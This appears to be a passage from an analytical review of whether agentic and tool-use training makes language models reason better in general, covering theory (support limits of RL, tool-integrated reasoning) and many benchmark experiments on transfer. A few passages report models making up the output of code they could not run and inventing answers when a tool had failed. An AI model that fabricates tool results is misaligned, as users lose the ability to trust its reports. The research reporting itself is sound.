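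Developers can't get the same effect by updating a model after every conversation, because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. Sutton and Javed propose giving each weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change with each new example. They would also keep adding randomly initialised units to the network to keep its units varied. Javed doubts that developers could convert an existing model to this method and thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch. If he is right, more agentic training won't give today's models the ability he cares about.

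Astra's results challenge another of their claims. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this to systems that discover their own abstractions. Astra, which came later, recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand while playing the ARC games, then used the shorthand to plan. In a maze game where it could run code, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. On a small scale, this looks very much like what Sutton said was missing.

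Sutton and Javed's earlier remarks suggest two replies. The first is that Astra's weights stayed fixed, so it had learned nothing it could keep. This is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that could keep and use good notes for years would lack very little in practice. The second is that the ARC-AGI-3 games are tiny compared with the real world and include nothing like Javed's example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation. The drone would have to learn from its own flights, because no expert knows what training data to write for it and no simulation captures the wear in its motors.

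Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that what language models mainly lack is a good world model. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that predicts the next state of the world in abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details, and then chooses the actions with the best predicted results. LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the physical world to teach such a model. On this view, a language model can call a robot arm as a tool and still be bad at predicting what the arm will do. Success in simple grid games is only weak evidence against him, because he is concerned with the continuous, cluttered world that a camera records.

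Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks lack symbolic machinery, meaning explicit rules and variables that a program can manipulate exactly. A system that combines the two is called neurosymbolic, and a language model with a code interpreter is a simple example. If the interpreter does what the network can't do reliably, the combined system can improve while the network's own reasoning stays the same. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model was building symbolic world models. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

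The result supports only part of Marcus's position. ARC Prize gave Astra no code interpreter in its standard harness, yet Astra still wrote symbolic notes. So symbolic models seem to be useful, as Marcus has argued for years, but the network produced them without a separate program. If Astra learned to write such notes by practicing with code interpreters, this would be an example of the feedback claim. The recordings of its games can't show where the habit came from, and Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

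### Wide competence without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded job. One might translate contracts, another check them for errors and a third file them. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. The dispute would then matter less, because the range of tasks that AI can handle would grow as developers add systems, even if no system ever became better at reasoning by using another. MRKL, the 2022 design that routed questions to separate modules, was a small version of this idea.

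Since then, developers have mostly done the opposite, using one general model for programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games. But some of what Astra did fits Drexler's account. When it could run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game, including search programs and planners, and sometimes a small software library. These tools are narrow services made on demand, but a general model made them, which is a problem for Drexler's argument. If building a good tool for an unfamiliar task takes general reasoning, a world of specialised services still depends on general reasoning in the system that develops them, and the feedback claim still matters for that system.

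### Why the sceptics can't all be right

Aschenbrenner and Sutton both use the example of a new employee but draw opposite conclusions from it. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart person five minutes into a job, who is able but hasn't yet read the company's documents. He thinks a very long context could supply what is missing, noting that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned a language from a dictionary and grammar placed in its context. Sutton told Patel that employees become useful by learning about their particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could teach them in advance, and that this knowledge belongs in the weights. Researchers could compare the two ideas by placing an agent with fixed weights and a large store of notes in one company for six months. If its work kept improving as a person's would, Aschenbrenner's solution would be enough. If its work levelled off after a few weeks while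 an agent with changing weights kept improving, the result would favour Sutton's view.

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on enormous increases in computation, while Sutskever doubts that even 100 times more would transform everything and thinks the field needs new ideas. Their views of models' existing ability also conflict, because unhobbling works only if the ability is already there, and Sutskever thinks models know much more than people but understand it much less deeply. He is closer to Sutton on continual learning, and imagines a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who learns each job after being deployed. But he doesn't share Sutton's view that language models are the wrong starting point.

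Agentic training might raise a model's score on a no-tool test, in subjects it had never practised, by 10 points compared with an equally trained control. Aschenbrenner could say that the training had brought out ability the model already had, and pass@k would help to show whether he was right. Someone who believes that skills stay near the training tasks would have to admit that these had transferred, though Chollet would still ask how much practice the model had needed to gain the 10 points. Sutton and Javed could accept the result and keep their view, because the model would still stop learning once it was released. If the score didn't change, Aschenbrenner could still expect larger models to reach AGI, while Sutton would see no reason to think that any model of this kind ever will.

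## What tools add, and what remains when they are removed

Theory can explain how a tool widens the range of solutions a model can reach, but only tests without the tool can show whether the model retains anything in its weights from practicing with it.

### What reinforcement learning on text can reach

A model's support on a given problem is the set of answers to which it assigns a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash* that RL on text alone cannot enlarge this set. RL strengthens attempts that the model has made, so a correct solution that the model never writes can never earn a reward. If q is the base model and π is the trained one, then supp(π) ⊆ supp(q). They call this restriction the "invisible leash".

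Within these limits, RL changes how often each solution appears. Suppose a base model writes one correct solution in 3% of its attempts and another in 1%, and fails in the rest. If training pushes toward correct answers as hard as possible, the trained model will, in theory, write the first solution 75% of the time and the second 25%. It would always be correct, but would use only the two solutions the base model could already write.

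Taken literally, the theorem does not limit a real language model, because such a model gives every token at least a tiny probability, which puts every possible text in its support from the start. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to empirical support, which contains only the solutions whose probability is above a small threshold ε, such as 1 in 10,000. Training will hardly ever sample a solution below the threshold.

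They also prove an upper limit on how likely such a solution can become after one update, but the limit is loose. It includes the term √(2δ), where δ measures how far earlier training has moved the model from its starting point. If δ is 0.01, this term alone is 0.14, so a solution that the base model almost never writes could appear in 14% of attempts without exceeding the limit.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version, Skywork-OR1-7B, thousands of attempts at each question in 13 benchmarks. Both models solved 2,685 of the questions at least once. The trained model also solved 26 that the base model never did, but it never solved 86 that the base model did. Yet the trained model was more reliable, averaging 74.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, against the base model's 69.2%. This is close to what we would expect from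 Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling".

### Why a tool widens the range

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that a tool can let a model exceed these limits. They compare a model that can only write text with the same model connected to a tool. The model with the tool can ignore it, so it can still write any solution that the text-only model can. To show that it can also do more, they need a problem that is practically impossible to solve without the tool.

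A random oracle is an idealised function that returns a random string for each new input and repeats that string if it receives the same input again. Studying the input gives no clue to the output, so a model without access to the oracle has to guess. A 20-bit output has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible values, so a guess is right about once in a million tries. A model with access gets the answer with one call.

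Suppose the model gets everything else in the solution right half the time. Its probability of producing the full solution is then 0.5 if it can call the oracle and about 0.0000005 if it can't. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the solution is in the model's empirical support with the oracle and far outside it without. RL wouldn't close the gap, because training would almost never sample the right string. In their experiment, Lin and Xu sampled eight attempts per problem and went through the problems three times. Twenty-four guesses would include the right 20-bit string with a probability of only about 1 in 44,000.

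Few real problems depend on a random string, though looking up today's weather is similar. Calculation is different, because a model could in principle write out every step a computer performs. Lin and Xu therefore prove a second theorem about how many tokens this would take.

Their example is checking every number from 1 to 10,000,000. A program for this takes a few dozen tokens, because a loop is the same length however many numbers it covers. A model that wrote out each check in ten tokens would need 100 million tokens. The models in Lin and Xu's experiment could write at most 16,384, enough for about 1,600 checks. For any token budget, some problems are large enough that a method fits the budget as a program but not as written-out steps.

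The theorem compares methods, but a text-only model may know a better one. The model can't add the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. A model with a code interpreter doesn't need the formula, so the tool could remove a reason to learn some mathematics. But it could also help a model discover the formula by trying small cases.

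Both theorems compare a model that has a tool with the same model that lacks it, so they say nothing about the feedback claim.

### How much tools add in practice

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B by RL to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. On 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, the trained model with its interpreter solved 51.3% in one attempt, while the original model without tools solved 35.9%. With 256 attempts per problem, the scores were 82.0% and 68.4%. The original model therefore didn't catch up when given more attempts, whereas base models often do catch up with versions trained by RL on text.

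The tool was useful for more than arithmetic. One problem asked for which pairs of numbers m and n, each up to 100, a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another could fit inside a certain circle. The model turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found that 940 had a solution. Even on the problems that depended least on computation, the trained model with its tool was about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts.

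Like the invented experiment with the 35-point difference, these comparisons change two things at once, since one model has both extra training and a tool while the other has neither. Lin and Xu would have had to run the trained model without its interpreter to separate the two effects.

Comparing a single model's scores with and without tools avoids this problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists such scores for six models on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic subjects. The scores with tools come from search agents.

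| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 26.3 | 35.2 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 19.3 |

The gain from tools varies widely between models and doesn't depend only on how well a model reasons without them. GPT-5 was 2.4 points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking without tools but 9.7 points behind with them. Tools also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 25.2 points to 14.0, perhaps because a search can supply facts that the stronger models already know.

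Scores without tools have also risen from one generation of models to the next. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared two Qwen models of similar size without tools. On problems from the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, the older Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 75.6% and the newer Qwen3.5-35B scored 85.8%. On BeyondAIME, a harder benchmark, they scored 65.9% and 72.5%. The feedback claim predicts a rise like this, but better pre-training data or more RL without tools could also have caused it.

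DeepSeek's results show that scores can rise without practice with tools. The company made an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, called Speciale, whose RL used only reasoning data and penalised long answers less. Speciale scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, against 25.1% for the standard model, whose training included agentic tasks. But Speciale also wrote longer answers, averaging about 35,000 tokens compared with 21,000, so the result doesn't show that agentic training held the standard model back.

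### When offering a tool lowers the score

Giving a model a tool can lower its accuracy even if it almost never uses the tool. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking a Python interpreter on BeyondAIME, its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The model made almost no calls, so bad results from the interpreter can't explain the drop. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking made about seven calls per 100 attempts, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. A third model, trained to answer without long reasoning, used the interpreter more often and fell from 51.3% to 39.5%.

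The tests with tools covered 400 attempts, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The drops of 8 and 12 points are less likely to be chance. Cheng and colleagues think the prompt about the tool disrupts reasoning that the model would otherwise have completed.

Lin and Xu's first theorem has a gap. A model with a tool can still write every text-only solution with a probability above zero, but the theorem concerns solutions whose probability is above a threshold ε. If merely offering a tool makes a good text-only solution less likely, its probability can fall below ε. In their experiment, about nine of the 512 problems (1.8%) were solved by the original model but not by the tool-trained model. The tool-trained model gained 15.4%, so the tool was still a large net benefit.

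*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of describing a tool in the prompt without letting the model use it. The two models tested answered questions about images and could normally call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. When the prompt didn't mention the tool, they scored 48.4% and 53.0%. When the prompt described the tool but the software blocked its use, the scores fell to 42.6% and 40.0%.

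*AutoTIR* (2025) describes a model that learned through RL to decide when to call a tool. When instructed in the prompt not to use tools, the model scored much lower on every benchmark, and the paper concludes that its improvement over the original model would be limited without them. This counts against the feedback claim, but the instruction may itself lower the score, so a cleaner test would remove both the tool and every mention of it.

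### How tool training can damage reasoning

Cheng and colleagues tried to teach models to use Python without making them worse at reasoning in text. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the models to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. When every training example used the Python interpreter, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It also ran out of tokens in 44% of its attempts, which the original model never did.

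In one of the failed attempts, for example, the problem involved sums of powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign. The model wrote a Python program to check whether 31 is the sum of exactly four such terms. No interpreter was available, so it made up an output in which 31 was not such a sum, although 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. The model inferred a false pattern from this output and wrote more programs, whose outputs it also made up. It ended up repeating almost the same line more than 1,500 times, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

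Writing code could help a model reason even if the code is never run, because the model has to name the quantities and put the steps in order. The symbolic notes that Astra wrote without a code interpreter in the ARC-AGI-3 games may be an example. The attempt above failed because the model invented the program's output. The program might have been useful if the model had worked through it by hand on a small case.

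Much of the lost accuracy may also have come from attempts that never finished. If all the attempts that ran out of tokens counted as wrong, the model got about 61% of the finished ones right (34.1/0.56). This figure probably overstates the model's ability, because attempts at hard problems are more likely to run out of tokens. But it suggests that the model retained much of its mathematical ability and had picked up a habit that kept it from reaching an answer.

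Adding text-only examples to the training data repaired most of the damage. The model then scored 49.0% without tools and ran out of tokens in 19% of its attempts. Its accuracy with tools barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.0%. So the loss depended on the mixture of examples, not on learning to use the tool itself. Cheng and colleagues compared only these two mixtures, so their results don't show how the damage grows as the share of tool examples rises.

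Their full method involved several other choices:

- They selected problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with tools than without. This raised the student's HMMT accuracy with tools to 75.0%, against 69.6% with randomly chosen problems.
- They preferred a teacher that wrote many short programs. Students of GPT-OSS-120B made about 29 calls per attempt, while students of MiniMax-M2.7, which wrote longer programs, made about one and produced much longer answers.
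- They discarded examples longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised HMMT accuracy from 78.3% to 82.5% in a comparison that already used mixed data.

RL followed SFT and rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for using the tool. For the larger model, RL was stable when it began after eight passes through the SFT examples. It collapsed if it began after one pass, when the model was calling the tool often but badly, or after 16, when the model had begun to copy its teacher's quirks.

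The trained models used the interpreter differently from the original models. On one counting problem, the original 30-billion-parameter model reasoned in text and got 75.625, although a count must be a whole number. It then wrote a program with the same mistaken assumptions, which silently rounded the result down to 75. The trained model ran code throughout its reasoning and found the correct answer, 88. The models also scored higher on science and programming tests after practicing mathematics.

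The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on BeyondAIME after different kinds of training.

| Training | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| SFT on tool examples only | 34.1 | 53.5 |
| SFT on tool and text examples | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| Full method, including RL | 58.5 | 71.3 |

After training with the full method, the model scored about 4 points higher without tools than it had at the start. The larger model gained 5 points on BeyondAIME and 6 on HMMT. But the smaller model fell from 82.5% to 79.2% on AIME 2025.

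These gains are consistent with the feedback claim, but they could also come from other parts of the training. The RL stage used 4,325 problems, each in one version with tools and one without, so the models also got a great deal of practice at reasoning in text. The SFT stage had already exposed them to a larger model's solutions. A fair comparison would need a model that went through the same stages using only text versions, and Cheng and colleagues report no such control.

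### Tool training against equal training without tools

Ma and colleagues included an equally trained control. They trained two versions of each of two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 15,000 questions about images. One version could use a crop-and-zoom tool during training, while the control could not. Both were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The researchers then tested all the models without the tool on six benchmarks.

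Models trained with the tool became about 15 points more accurate without it, but the controls, trained without the tool, improved just as much. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it, while Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%. In the tool-trained models, the improvement in accuracy without the tool accounted for 70% or more of the change during training by Ma and colleagues' measure, and changes in the benefit from having the tool accounted for the rest. This improvement doesn't seem to support the feedback claim, because the models had evidently learned from practising the questions and gained nothing measurable from the tool.

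The experiment can't rule out a small effect. At checkpoints during training, the two versions of each model differed by nearly 2 points on average, and some of those differences may have been due to chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a real benefit of 1 point, though not one of 10 points.

A proponent could more convincingly object that the models never became very good with the tool. Training mainly taught them not to let the tool spoil answers they could have got right alone. They hardly improved at using it on questions that remained too hard without it. Ma and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training. In 100 cases where the model hadn't called the tool, it should have done so in 82. In 99 cases where it had, it cropped the wrong area in 52. An experiment in which tool use improved so little is a weak test of whether better tool use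 improves reasoning.

Simply making a model use its tool more often doesn't seem to help. Lin and Xu changed their training to favour early use of Python, which raised the number of calls per problem on AIME 2025 from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues rewarded their model for using its zoom tool. It then used the tool far more often, but its accuracy rose only slightly.

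Kim and colleagues got their best result by rewarding variety in the model's attempts, even though the model still used tools less as training went on. They conclude that early practice with a tool helps by making a model explore more. If so, the tool may be only one way to get the benefit. Giving the same reward to the model they barred from using tools would show whether exploring in text works equally well.

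The experiments with something close to an equally trained control give these results.

| Experiment | Trained with tools (%) | Trained without tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues, arithmetic problems | 14.8 | 9.6 | +5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, questions about 3D space | 59.2 | 58.1 | +1.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | 63.6 | 64.4 | −0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | 68.1 | 67.8 | +0.3 |

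Schick and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested their models without any tools. Kim and colleagues' model could still use its tool, but by the end it rarely did. Only Schick and colleagues found a large difference between the tool-trained model and its control, and their control never saw the worked sums in the tool calls. Where both versions practised the same questions, their scores differed by about a point or less.

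These results are weak support for the feedback claim, but the experiments tested only a narrow part of it. They all used short tasks and tested the model on problems much like those it had practised. Amodei expects general gains to come from training across a wide range of environments, as do Barnett and colleagues, and none of these experiments tried that.

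## Whether practice in one environment helps in others

If training on long and varied tasks makes a model reason better in general, it should at least make the model better at other agentic tasks. Researchers can test this by training a model in one environment and testing it in another, with tools available in both. Improvement in the second environment wouldn't establish the feedback claim, because the model still has its tools. But if a model trained to shop online gets worse at household tasks, the training has done little to make it more general.

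The test environment can differ from the training environment by as little as a renamed tool or as much as a new subject. The results only partly fit the expectation that transfer weakens steadily as this difference grows.

### Changing the tools but keeping the task

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world from a database of places in Beijing, with invented names and phone numbers. Twelve tools each turn one kind of information into another. For example, to find the coordinates of the place with the phone number 00001433, a model has to look up the name from the number, then the coordinates from the name. The longest questions take six steps. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another by reinforcement learning (RL). On 880 new questions about different places, the original model got about 29% right, the SFT model 82% and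 the RL model 91%.

The SFT model relied heavily on tool names. When the researchers renamed `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, without changing what it did, the SFT model's accuracy fell to 67%, while the RL model's stayed at 91%. In a harder test, a tool kept its name, but its description now ruled out its old purpose, and a new tool took over that job. The SFT model lost about half its accuracy, and the RL model lost less. The RL model was also better at following error messages with instructions to switch tools. The SFT model often carried on as if its call had worked and made up the result.

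RL helped much less when the order of the steps changed. Lv and colleagues reversed some tools, so a tool that had found a name from a phone number now found the number from the name. Both models did much worse, often because they kept to the order they had practised. Adding irrelevant background to the questions cut the RL model's accuracy from 91% to 61% and the SFT model's from 82% to 75%. Even in this small world, it is too simple to say that RL generalises and SFT memorises.

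SFT also made the model worse at recognising impossible tasks. When a necessary tool had permanently failed, the original model declined to answer 12% of the time, but the SFT model almost never declined. The RL model usually detected the failure but still tended to invent an answer, probably because every problem in its training had an answer.

More varied training data repaired much of this damage. Lv and colleagues altered about 30% of the SFT examples by rewriting tool names, inserting unexpected errors or making the task impossible. The loss of accuracy on the misleading tool name shrank from 50% to 4%, and the model declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks. But the improvement came mostly where the new examples matched the test. Adding only impossible tasks taught the model to decline them but left a 39% loss on the misleading name. Rewriting tool names helped more widely, also reducing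 the loss on the reversed tools from 28% to 11%.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between RL and imitation when the tasks changed. They used RL on 13 kinds of puzzle to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write small programs as tools and then call them. The model scored 85.2% on these puzzles and 79.9% on ten kinds it hadn't practised. A model of the same size that had learned to use Python by imitating a larger one scored 92.2% on the first set and 63.2% on the second. The two models used different kinds of tools, so imitation may not explain the whole difference.

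RL clearly helped the model with the puzzles it had not practised. The original model scored 58.3% on them in a simple harness that asked it to write tools, about 22 points less than after training. But a more elaborate harness raised the original model's score to 76.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without changing the weights, as we would expect from Aschenbrenner's account of "unhobbling".

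### One card game in different harnesses

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what they hold from a limited number of clues. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in games of two to five players. A harness can make the game much easier by listing what each hidden card could still be. Without that list, the model has to deduce the possibilities and track them throughout the game.

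*Playing with Fire* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the card game Hanabi in three harnesses, which differ in how much information they give the model and how much they leave it to work out. A 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly in the harnesses it trained in, which gave it plenty of information, but the improvement did not carry over to an unfamiliar harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one harness could also worsen its performance in another it had already trained in. A 120-billion-parameter model had more knowledge of the game before training, and its improvement carried over to every unfamiliar harness.

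The paper concludes that training on a task transfers only if the model is already competent at it. This is plausible, because a model that has learned the rules can recognise the same game in a new display, while a weaker one may only learn how to respond to a particular display. But the two models differ in size as well as in skill at Hanabi. To separate the effects of size and skill, researchers could first teach the small model to play well by some other method and then repeat the RL.

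The small model did improve at hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi. The researchers trained it on FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 problems they built in which a model has to reconstruct what players could believe about hidden cards. At first, the model almost never solved one of these in a single attempt. The training raised the share of the logic problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 15% to 37%, and further RL on Hanabi raised it to 61%. But the model's skill at tracking the game's state still didn't carry over directly to a new harness.

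The model improved on unrelated logic problems but failed at the same game in a different format. It may have learned to sustain a long chain of deductions, since its attempts also became longer. That would help with hard logic problems but not with reading an unfamiliar display. If this is right, the first part of the gain may owe little to acting in an environment, because reconstructing beliefs about cards is closer to solving a written puzzle than to playing a game. A comparison with a model given the same amount of RL on ordinary logic puzzles would show whether Hanabi mattered.

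The measure also makes the improvement look larger than it would in single attempts. If all the logic problems were equally hard, solving 15%, 37% and 61% of them at least once in eight tries would mean succeeding in about 2%, 6% and 11% of individual attempts. That is more than a fivefold increase, but the model would still fail in most attempts.

Training on FIREWORKS also made later learning faster. When the researchers rewarded the model for both tracking the game and rating moves, the two goals interfered and slowed its progress. A model trained first on FIREWORKS reached the original model's reward level in about half as many steps. This faster learning would count toward intelligence under Chollet's definition, although the later task came from the same game.

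### Four very different environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in others. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a request. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. SciWorld simulates laboratory experiments in text, with more possible actions and longer procedures. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

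The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with RL in WebShop, and the other with SFT on expert runs in SciWorld mixed with the model's own runs in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained each with RL for 150 steps in a single environment, and repeated every experiment three times.

In preliminary experiments, the model's scores in unseen environments fell as it improved in its training environment. The main results confirmed this. The table gives success rates for the models that began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

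| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in the environment where it trained, but all 12 scores in other environments fell. Some of the falls are small enough to be chance, and the 12 comparisons share only four starting scores, but the direction is consistent. Results were similar for the models that began without SFT, though Liu and colleagues left SciWorld out of that comparison because these models still almost never succeeded in it.

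| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

Only the two Sokoban scores rose outside the training environment, by 1.5 and 0.3 points. WebShop scores fell by more than half, perhaps because the starting model had only just learned that task.

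Similarity between environments mattered little. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld much more than it resembles Sokoban, but the model trained in Sokoban scored higher in SciWorld (13.0%) than the one trained in ALFWorld (10.0%). This is some evidence against the view that skills spread to the most similar tasks first.

Liu and colleagues think two other features of the training environment matter more. One is how much information the model has to sort through at each step, which they estimate from the length of the text describing the situation. The other is how much planning the task takes, which they estimate from the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps. The table compares these features with the changes in success rates for the models that began with SFT.

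| Trained in | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Gain where trained (points) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |

ALFWorld has the shortest descriptions, and training there reduced performance in other environments the most. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and the model trained in ALFWorld also learned the most, so it may have forgotten more for that reason. To check this, the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban. The gain there rose to 68.4 points, more than in ALFWorld, but the average loss elsewhere rose only to 4.7 points. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, though longer training did increase them.

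Another experiment tested the role of information more directly by adding irrelevant details to about half of the training attempts, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in a household scene. This raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments and lowered three. The WebShop model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld when trained with the added details and 17.0% when trained without them, compared with 21.9% before any RL. That was the only score to end above its starting point, so the added details mostly reduced the losses from RL. Lv and colleagues' RL model, which lost 30 points when its questions contained irrelevant background, might have benefited from the same kind of practice.

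### Training on many kinds of task

Barnett and colleagues call for training in thousands of environments, so they would not be surprised that training in just one gives poor results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an experiment closer to their proposal, in which an agent built 1,827 small environments. The agent collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote tools for querying the data, and invented tasks along with programs to check the answers. One task is to plan a three-day trip starting in Hangzhou without repeating any hotel, restaurant or attraction, and with a limit on meal costs that depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets all these conditions is hard, but a program can easily check whether a given plan does.

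DeepSeek trained a model by RL on these tasks alone and tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. One, τ²-Bench, simulates customer service. The other two, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, connect models to software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Scores rose substantially on all three. An experimental model whose RL used only search and code environments showed no such improvement.

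The synthetic set contained only 4,417 tasks, which suggests that variety mattered more than volume. But the benchmarks also resemble the synthetic tasks more than they resemble debugging, because the benchmarks and the synthetic tasks both require a model to call unfamiliar functions and satisfy a list of conditions. The two models may also have differed in ways other than their RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

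Surge AI (2026) reports transfer in the other direction, from office work to code. It trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on long tasks in 27 categories, involving documents, spreadsheets, planning and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose by 5.8 points. Surge sells this kind of training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

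Surge thinks the model learned to keep track of its goal and check its progress. In one coding task, a parser had to preserve certain line-break characters. The original model did this at first, then undid it because an old test required the characters to be removed. The trained model correctly identified the test as out of date. The original model made a similar mistake in an office task that allowed only second-year courses. It identified a statistics course as a first-year course, then chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. Across SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model made smaller changes and ran tests earlier and more often. This is what Barnett and colleagues would hope to see if long tasks train general habits.

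Surge chose examples in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, so they illustrate its explanation but don't test it. Surge itself calls the explanation an interpretation of the model's behaviour. The training probably also included some coding, such as writing short scripts, because the tools in Surge's account of what appears to be the same training include a terminal and bash, a command language. The training began with SFT, so the model may have learned good habits from the worked examples before RL started.

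Practice evidently helped most on tasks like those in training, but the model also improved on other tool benchmarks. It gained 17.3 points on new tasks from Surge's collection and 9.6 on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark with the same name as the collection. It gained 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, which tests function calls.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They then tested it, with the same tool, on questions from other fields. The test sets were GPQA, which contains difficult science questions; TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems; and WebInstruct, which covers many subjects. In a chemistry problem, for example, a model can use Python to calculate the gas pressures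 at which a reaction reaches equilibrium.

| Model | GPQA (%) | TheoremQA (%) | WebInstruct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
| Original, with the interpreter | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| Trained, with the interpreter | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 53.2 |

A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. It averaged 51.8% without tools, 46.6% with an interpreter it hadn't trained to use, and 62.0% after training to use it. Three other methods of teaching the smaller model to use an interpreter gave averages between 48.9% and 52.1%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one training method.

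Training raised the smaller model's score with the interpreter by 14.5 points, but 6 of those points only made up for what the interpreter had taken off the score before training. The other 8.5 could have come from better use of the tool, from better reasoning gained by solving mathematics problems, or from both. Chen and colleagues report no control model trained with the same amount of RL but without the interpreter. If such a model had averaged 52%, having the tool would account for only about 1 of the 8.5 points. This is plausible because Ma and colleagues' controls improved as much as their tool-trained models.

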